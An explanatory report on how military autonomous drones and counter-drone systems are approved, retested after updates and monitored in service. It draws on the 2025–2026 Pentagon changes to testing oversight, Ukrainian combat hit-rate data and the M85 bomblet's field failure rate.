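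Requiring states to follow a testing procedure looks more realistic than requiring them to reach a particular result. A state could undertake to write down the expected conditions and the error limit before testing, withhold the test data from the developer, have someone outside the programme check the result, and repeat these steps after material changes. It could report that it had done so without revealing the results. Other governments would still have to trust that the work was done well, but a state with no test records would find it harder to make such a report.

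## Approving, fielding and retesting the system

The hypothetical navy's drone now has trial results, a legal opinion and draft conditions of use, and an official has to decide whether it goes to sea. Suppose its operators stopped 27 of 30 planted errors, and because of that result the drone is allowed to encounter at most 8 civilian craft per mission near the port. The official can make a separate decision for each use.

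| Decision | When it fits | The navy's drone |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The evidence covers every use in the requirement | Not justified, because trials covered only two settings |
| Conditional release | The evidence covers some uses | Supervised attacks in the cleared sea area, and attacks in the channel if a person approves each shot |
| Time-limited release | The need is urgent and the evidence is promising but incomplete | A second channel, for 90 days, while trials there continue |
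| Refusal | The risk is too high, or the evidence is too thin to tell | Attacks off the port with nobody approving each shot |

Conditional release will probably be the usual outcome for machine-learning software, because no trial covers every setting. Crews need conditions they can apply. For example, a limit of 8 craft works only if somebody counts them before launch, and "good visibility" must be defined as a distance in metres. A time-limited release should expire automatically on a fixed date, since few units would voluntarily return a weapon that seems to work.

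### Who accepts the remaining risk

Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a service's acquisition executive can accept high risks, a programme executive officer can accept serious ones, and the programme manager can accept the rest. A hazard that could kill counts as a medium risk if engineers rate it improbable, so the decision to accept it falls to the programme manager, the person who most needs the programme to succeed.

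One office now holds much of the authority to approve and field drones. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in June, covers small and medium-sized drones, most uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, counter-drone systems, and autonomy and swarming software. It excludes the largest existing programmes. The portfolio manager decides whether a programme passes its milestones, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational testing and determines when a system is ready for mass production. The manager may also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

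This has an advantage, because a single named person can stop a bad weapon quickly and can't blame a committee for releasing one. But the same person must deliver drones under a memorandum that calls speed of execution "paramount", and halting one would mean admitting that the office's programme had failed. The manager reports test outcomes to the deputy secretary every quarter, but those reports also come from the office being judged. The memorandum doesn't mention senior review, which presumably still applies to autonomous weapons that need it.

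Whoever signs, other people must be able to check the decision later. For that, the record has to contain:

- the exact hardware, software version, model weights and reporting threshold
- the test results, including failures and disputed scores
- the conditions of use, and the settings that nobody tested
- each remaining hazard, with its estimated rate, the confidence limit and the name of the person who accepted it
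- the legal review, any senior approval and any waiver
- the date, changes or incidents that would end the approval
- objections from testers, lawyers or users, and the official's reasons for overruling them

Objections are the easiest item to leave out and probably the most useful after an accident, because they show what the official knew.

### What triggers a retest

An approval covers the system that testers examined, in the conditions where they examined it. Five kinds of change can take a system outside those limits.

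| Change | What could go wrong | The least that testers should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The software loses an old skill while its average improves | A comparison on stored images, class by class, then some live runs |
| New sensor | Pictures differ in sharpness, colour or noise from the training pictures | Bench tests, and flights in each kind of light and weather |
| New target type | The software confuses the new target with objects it used to label correctly | Tests of every class that resembles the new one |
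| New theatre | Scenery and civilian traffic change, so more of the alerts are wrong | False-alarm trials there, and the calculation behind the conditions of use |
| New enemy countermeasure | Decoys, camouflage or jamming defeat the software or the link | Trials against that countermeasure, with operators |

Engineers order the changes to weights, sensors and target types, so a programme can require a test before each one. An enemy can repaint its launchers without warning, so the service has to detect changes of this kind while the system is in use.

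Small declines in performance can also add up over several updates. If a rule allows each version to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could make the system ten points worse without breaking the rule. Testers should compare every update with both the previous version and the last version that passed full trials.

If the Pentagon accepted CSIS's argument that targeting software is itself a weapon, updating a headquarters targeting program could require the same retesting as fitting a missile with a new seeker.

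### Comparing two software versions

A regression test compares the old and new versions' answers on the same recorded scenes, to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose the developers of the launcher-finding drone retrain its software on thousands of new pictures, mostly of lorries. The test set contains 1,000 objects, each from a separate encounter.

| Class | Objects | Old version correct | New version correct |
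|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher, model A | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Launcher, model B | 50 | 47 | 36 |
| Lorries | 800 | 720 | 768 |
| Ambulances | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| All objects | 1,000 | 905 (90.5%) | 947 (94.7%) |

Average accuracy rises by more than four points, but recognition of model B falls from 94% to 72%. Lorries make up four-fifths of the test set, so they dominate the average. Machine-learning researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for this kind of loss, in which training on new examples overwrites what a model learned from old ones.

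To see whether the drop could be luck, testers look at the model B launchers on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old version was right on 12 of them and the new version on 1. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of 12 or more out of 13 favouring the old version would then be 14 / 2¹³, or about 0.2%, so the drop is almost certainly real.

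A smaller loss would be harder to detect. With 3 disagreements favouring the old version and 1 favouring the new, the same calculation gives 31%, which is too high to show that the update made the system worse. Even if the update made no new mistakes on the 50 launchers, testers could say with 95% confidence only that it introduces mistakes on fewer than about 6% of launchers. A rare class therefore needs extra examples, even if that makes it far more common in the test set than on the battlefield.

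In the ambulance row, both versions get 48 of 50 right, but the old one might have called the other two lorries while the new one calls them launchers. The new version would then be much more dangerous despite having the same accuracy. Testers should compare the wrong labels as well as count them.

The official could refuse this update, or release it only where the enemy has no model B launchers. A limited release would leave two approved versions in service, and somebody must make sure each unit has the right one. The programme should set a limit for each class before the developer delivers an update, since an update that raises the average by four points will otherwise be hard to refuse.

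### Why the Pentagon wants to go faster

Retests take time, and since 2025 the Pentagon's leaders have tried to remove delays. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," Hegseth wrote in a July 2025 memo obtained by Fox News. He let colonels and Navy captains buy and test drones independently. The main reason, according to the June 2026 memorandum, is that adversaries together make millions of unmanned systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them. The Department of War (2026) ordered monthly demonstrations of progress for its leading AI projects, and a first demonstration by users within six months.

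In June 2025, the Pentagon's commercial technology unit held a trial in Alaska to test whether long-range attack drones could hit targets under jamming. Two American companies attended, while the two Ukrainian companies on the project were flying their drones in combat at home, according to Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025). Trent Emeneker, who leads autonomy projects for the unit, told reporters that the United States was "really far behind".

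In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is that soldiers without a drone or a jammer are already in danger, so slow, careful approval may protect the programme more than the troops.

### The cuts at the operational test office

Six months before that speech, Hegseth had cut back the independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. His order of 27 May 2025 left it 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support within seven days. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the deployment of the best systems, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

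News reports differ on the size of the cut because they start from different staff counts. The office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, so going down to 46 staff is a cut of about half. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* counts 118 civilian employees before the order, and the Government Accountability Office counts 126 authorised civilian posts. Going down to 30 civilians is a cut of about three-quarters from either figure. The projected saving of $300 million a year was nearly 80% of a budget of about $377 million.

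GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) sets out the later effects, and Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the GAO report in detail. Staffing reached 45 positions by September 2025. Military Times calls this a partial recovery, but the order had allowed the same number, 30 civilians and 15 military staff, so it isn't clear that any civilian posts came back.

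The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation. The list included only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on a faster acquisition route. The remaining staff told auditors that they were covering more weapons, often outside their field, and that the office was short of expertise in electronic warfare. That shortage is a serious problem because the office has to judge how drones perform under jamming. The cuts also closed the directorate for policy and emerging technologies, which was presumably well placed to advise on testing AI.

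The accountability office concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). It found a greater risk of undocumented shortfalls but no confirmed case of a defective weapon reaching troops. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, because an office that examines fewer weapons will also find fewer defects.

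Outsiders also have less information. The test office removed its annual reports from public view in 2026, including old ones, and readers now need a Pentagon access card. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that the reports help to get dangerous faults fixed, and the law requires the office to publish them. The official's worry is plausible, but such reports revealed that the office's figures for the Navy's minehunting craft were much lower than the Navy's own. Programme managers have less reason to settle that kind of dispute honestly if they can keep it private.

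### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems changes how officials make release decisions. It limits repeat safety reviews, speeds up legal reviews, and sets three principles relevant to the evidence.

When another service or agency has already cleared a component, configuration, test result or safeguard, officials must use its documents to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat, ExecutiveGov reports. Reusing approvals makes sense for a test of whether a radio interferes with a radar. It is riskier for recognition software, because two bases can face the same drones but have very different birds, balloons and air traffic.

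Officials must also issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports a finding of "low or manageable" risk. The department's press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, doesn't define "manageable". It states that the memorandum doesn't change the rules on operational use or authorise any compromise of public safety.

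Finally, officials must count delay as an operational risk. A refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an approving office hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quotes Hegseth as writing that the Department "will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones." The task force will also keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safeguards, which should help reviewers however quickly they have to work.

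Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the changes concern lawyers' roles. The first version sent completed legal reviews through a deputy general counsel for the new drone office and gave that lawyer a part in coordinating a fielding review. The corrected copy routes them through the task force's legal adviser and drops the line about the fielding review. The Pentagon hasn't explained the changes. The corrected copy still directs officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

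The paperwork seems to make approval the easier choice for an official in doubt. An official who refuses approval has to justify it in writing to an organisation that exists to get counter-drone systems into use, while the department's summary mentions no such requirement for an official who approves.

The Federal Aviation Administration provides an outside check on domestic use. Under a November agreement between five departments, it will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks the precautions are inadequate. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying the department had shown on the southern border that lasers can operate safely alongside civil aviation. In February, border officers near El Paso had fired a Pentagon laser at what they took for cartel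 drones and hit metallic party balloons. They hadn't coordinated with the aviation agency, which then temporarily closed the airspace, according to The Cipher Brief.

### Weighing delay against error

Critics think the Pentagon is removing the people who would catch its mistakes. Senator Jack Reed called the test-office cuts "reckless and damaging". Robert Behler, who ran the office in the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do the work Congress requires. Supporters of faster fielding answer that delays also lead to deaths. They have evidence of need in *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), an advisory the Pentagon's inspector general issued in January 2026.

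Either side can be right, depending on the numbers. Suppose a base has a 2% chance each month of suffering a drone attack that would kill five people, and a new gun would stop half of such attacks. The gun would then prevent 0.05 expected deaths a month, so waiting three months for a trial would lead to 0.15 more expected deaths. Suppose also that the gun has a one in ten chance of a serious fault, which the trial would find and which would otherwise cause 0.3 expected deaths a month until somebody noticed it.

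If nobody noticed the fault for a year, skipping the trial would lead to 0.36 expected deaths, so the base should wait. If attacks were five times as likely, waiting would lead to 0.75 expected deaths, so the base should have the gun now. If good monitoring exposed the fault within a month, early release would lead to only 0.03 expected deaths.

So counting delay as a risk is reasonable if someone estimates the risk of error just as carefully. The example also suggests that an interim approval depends heavily on monitoring. An organisation that speeds up approvals while cutting the staff who look for faults makes early release more dangerous than it has to be.

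Testing can also be faster without being less rigorous. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in planning purchases, test in repeated small rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

### Project Agincourt and the proposed command

Project Agincourt is the effort to build a command for autonomous warfare. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote to industry in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", MeriTalk reports. They also promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They didn't specify in the letter when operational testing will begin.

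Competition results and combat records are better evidence than a contractor's claims, and combat is the condition that trials try to imitate. But each kind of evidence has weaknesses. Competitions overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose ten drones each have a true hit rate of 60% and fire 20 shots. The best score will average about 76% by luck alone, and the winner will probably score lower in its next 20 shots. A fresh trial of the winner would show this at little cost.

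Exercises cover few people and conditions. In an Army Research Laboratory study published in September, 13 soldiers ran a mixed formation of crewed and robotic vehicles for two weeks in a simulation. The workload they reported stayed stable as missions became more complex. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) points out that the study didn't show a real brigade manoeuvring with autonomous systems.

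*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memorandum with plans to hold talks with Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation sought for the project, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority, according to the memorandum.

It isn't settled who would test for the command. Under the present plan, a joint task force would both test and deploy the systems. The Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with operational test authority, National Law Review reports. The House bill has no such provision, and negotiators hadn't resolved the difference by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig. Under both the present plan and the Senate bill, the organisation that wants the drones would run the operational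 tests.

The military services already have their own test teams, so this wouldn't be new. This arrangement has been tolerable because a separate office reviews their major tests and reports to Congress, but that office now has less capacity to do so.

### What Ukraine's hit rates can prove

Ukraine is the obvious source of evidence on combat performance. Many of its attack drones now carry automated terminal guidance. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it, and the software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the link. Under American definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous.

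The sources of the best-known figures on drone autonomy do not seem to have published the number of launches behind them, or a rule for counting drones that disappeared. Kateryna Bondar wrote in a CSIS report of March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of engagements from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology body, told Reuters in October 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50% of their piloted drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80%. Makers of guidance modules have claimed that their products increase success rates several times over.

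A rule on whether to count declined missions can greatly change the measured success rate. Jakub Jajcay, who flew piloted drones with a Ukrainian unit, reported in *War on the Rocks* in 2025 that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. When he included missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, the rate fell to between 20 and 30%. For piloted drones in general, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British institute RUSI estimated that 60 to 80% failed to reach their targets.

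The same results can produce very different success rates, all accurate, depending on what is counted. Suppose a unit with guided drones receives 100 requests and declines 40 because of fog or jamming. Of the 60 drones it launches, 15 are lost before the pilot can lock on, and 36 of the other 45 hit. The guidance software has succeeded in 80% of its attempts, but only 60% of launches and 36% of requests have led to a hit. Comparing the guided drones' 80% with an older drone's hit rate of 36% per request would make the software look far better than it is.

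Misses also go unseen. Terminal guidance matters most when the link fails, but the pilot's video stops then too, so nobody knows whether the drone hit its target unless another drone is watching. Ukrainian units earn points toward equipment for hits they can prove on video, so they have more reason to film hits than to document misses.

Units also choose their missions. They may save guided drones for vehicles in the open in good light, where a pilot would do well too. Jajcay wrote that most of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. Makers tend to publish results from their best units. A drone that can finish its attack through jamming still has a clear advantage over one that can't. The reports agree that guidance helps, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

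Even in a war, a unit could make a fairer comparison by tossing a coin to decide whether each suitable target gets a guided or a piloted drone, and by counting every launch, including those with no known result. This would measure hits quite well but reveal little about autonomous target selection, because the pilot still chooses the target in these attacks.

Unintended engagements are harder to measure, since a video may show that a drone struck a lorry but not who was in it. Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 attacks, and investigators can identify the target in 600 and find no mistakes among them. For attacks like those 600, the error rate is below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. But if 5% of the other 400 hit the wrong object, the overall rate would be 2%. Combat data can therefore seldom prove that a serious error is rare, though they can prove that a failure happens and that a countermeasure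 works.

### Duds in tests and in war

A weapon can fail much more often in war than in tests, as Israel's M85 cluster bomblet did. A cluster shell scatters dozens of bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The M85 had a back-up mechanism to destroy it if the main fuse failed, and tests put its failure rate at about 1%. Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, used evidence from the strike sites to estimate that about 10% had failed.

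At the tested failure rate, two shells carrying 49 bomblets each would leave about one unexploded bomblet. At the rate found in Lebanon, they would leave about ten. Chance can't explain this gap, because if a test of 1,000 bomblets produced 10 duds, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence would be about 1.7%. King and his colleagues concluded that the tests didn't represent combat. Soldiers fire onto slopes, soft soil and trees, whereas testers prefer flat, hard ground where they can find the pieces.

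American figures also suggest, though less clearly, that cluster munitions fail more often in the field than in tests. When the United States decided to send cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, the Pentagon put their dud rate at no more than 2.35%, based on five tests between 1998 and 2020. The Congressional Research Service has noted that manufacturers commonly claim dud rates of 2 to 5%, while clearance specialists often report 10 to 30%. The M85 is better evidence because its test and field figures are for the same bomblet, whereas those ranges cover different munitions of different ages.

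Multiplying every test result by ten would be too crude. But the M85's back-up was a fairly simple mechanism, and recognition software can be disrupted by its surroundings in many more ways. A drone's automatic shut-off should also be tested in salt spray and after rough handling, since even a simple device can fail in the field. Investigators could walk the ground and count failed cluster bomblets, but an attack drone that hits the wrong lorry destroys both the lorry and its own memory, leaving them less evidence.

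### Watching the system in service

Monitoring therefore has to begin with a log that survives the mission. For each mission, the log should record the software version and settings, the sensor data, every label and its score, the operator's commands with their times, and how the mission ended. It should include objects the system left alone, because missed targets and correct refusals are recorded nowhere else. A one-way drone has to transmit its log before impact, and jamming may block the transmission. Missions without logs are likely to be the difficult ones, so a programme should report their number beside every error rate.

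Incident reports record problems that are missing from the log, such as a confusing display or an order the crew misunderstood. Crews need to report near misses too. They will report fewer if each one leads to punishment, so the office that collects the reports shouldn't discipline crews or depend on good results. Reviewers also have to check a sample of attacks that nobody reported, because a crew that approved the wrong target may never find out.

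The release record should already state what would suspend the system. Near the port, the navy's drone may encounter 8 civilian craft per mission. If it wrongly flags 1% of them and operators miss 24% of its mistakes, 50 missions will produce about four wrong labels and one unintended engagement, the most the navy accepted. The table compares three rules for suspending the drone.

| Suspend after this many in 50 missions | Chance if the drone is at the accepted limit | Chance if it flags three times as many craft wrongly |
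|---|---|---|
| One unintended engagement | 62% | 94% |
| Two unintended engagements | 25% | 78% |
| Nine wrong labels | 2% | 85% |

Wrong labels are a better measure than unintended engagements of whether the software has changed, because there are more of them. But by the time the worse drone has produced nine wrong labels, it will have attacked about two civilian boats. The navy should therefore also pause after the first unintended engagement, and accept that the drone will often turn out to be performing no worse than expected. A pause of a few days does little harm unless the enemy is attacking.

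Some events should suspend the system the first time they happen, including a failed shut-off, an attack outside the permitted area, and software that doesn't match the approved version. A known change in the enemy's decoys should also suspend it, at least for attacks that no person approves.

The local commander should be able to suspend the system immediately. During a suspension, the unit can return to the last approved version if the fault came with an update, or require a person to approve each shot if operators have shown that they can catch the mistake. The system should restart only after engineers can reproduce the cause of the failure, the system passes a retest that includes the scene in which it failed, and the official who accepted the original risk approves the restart.
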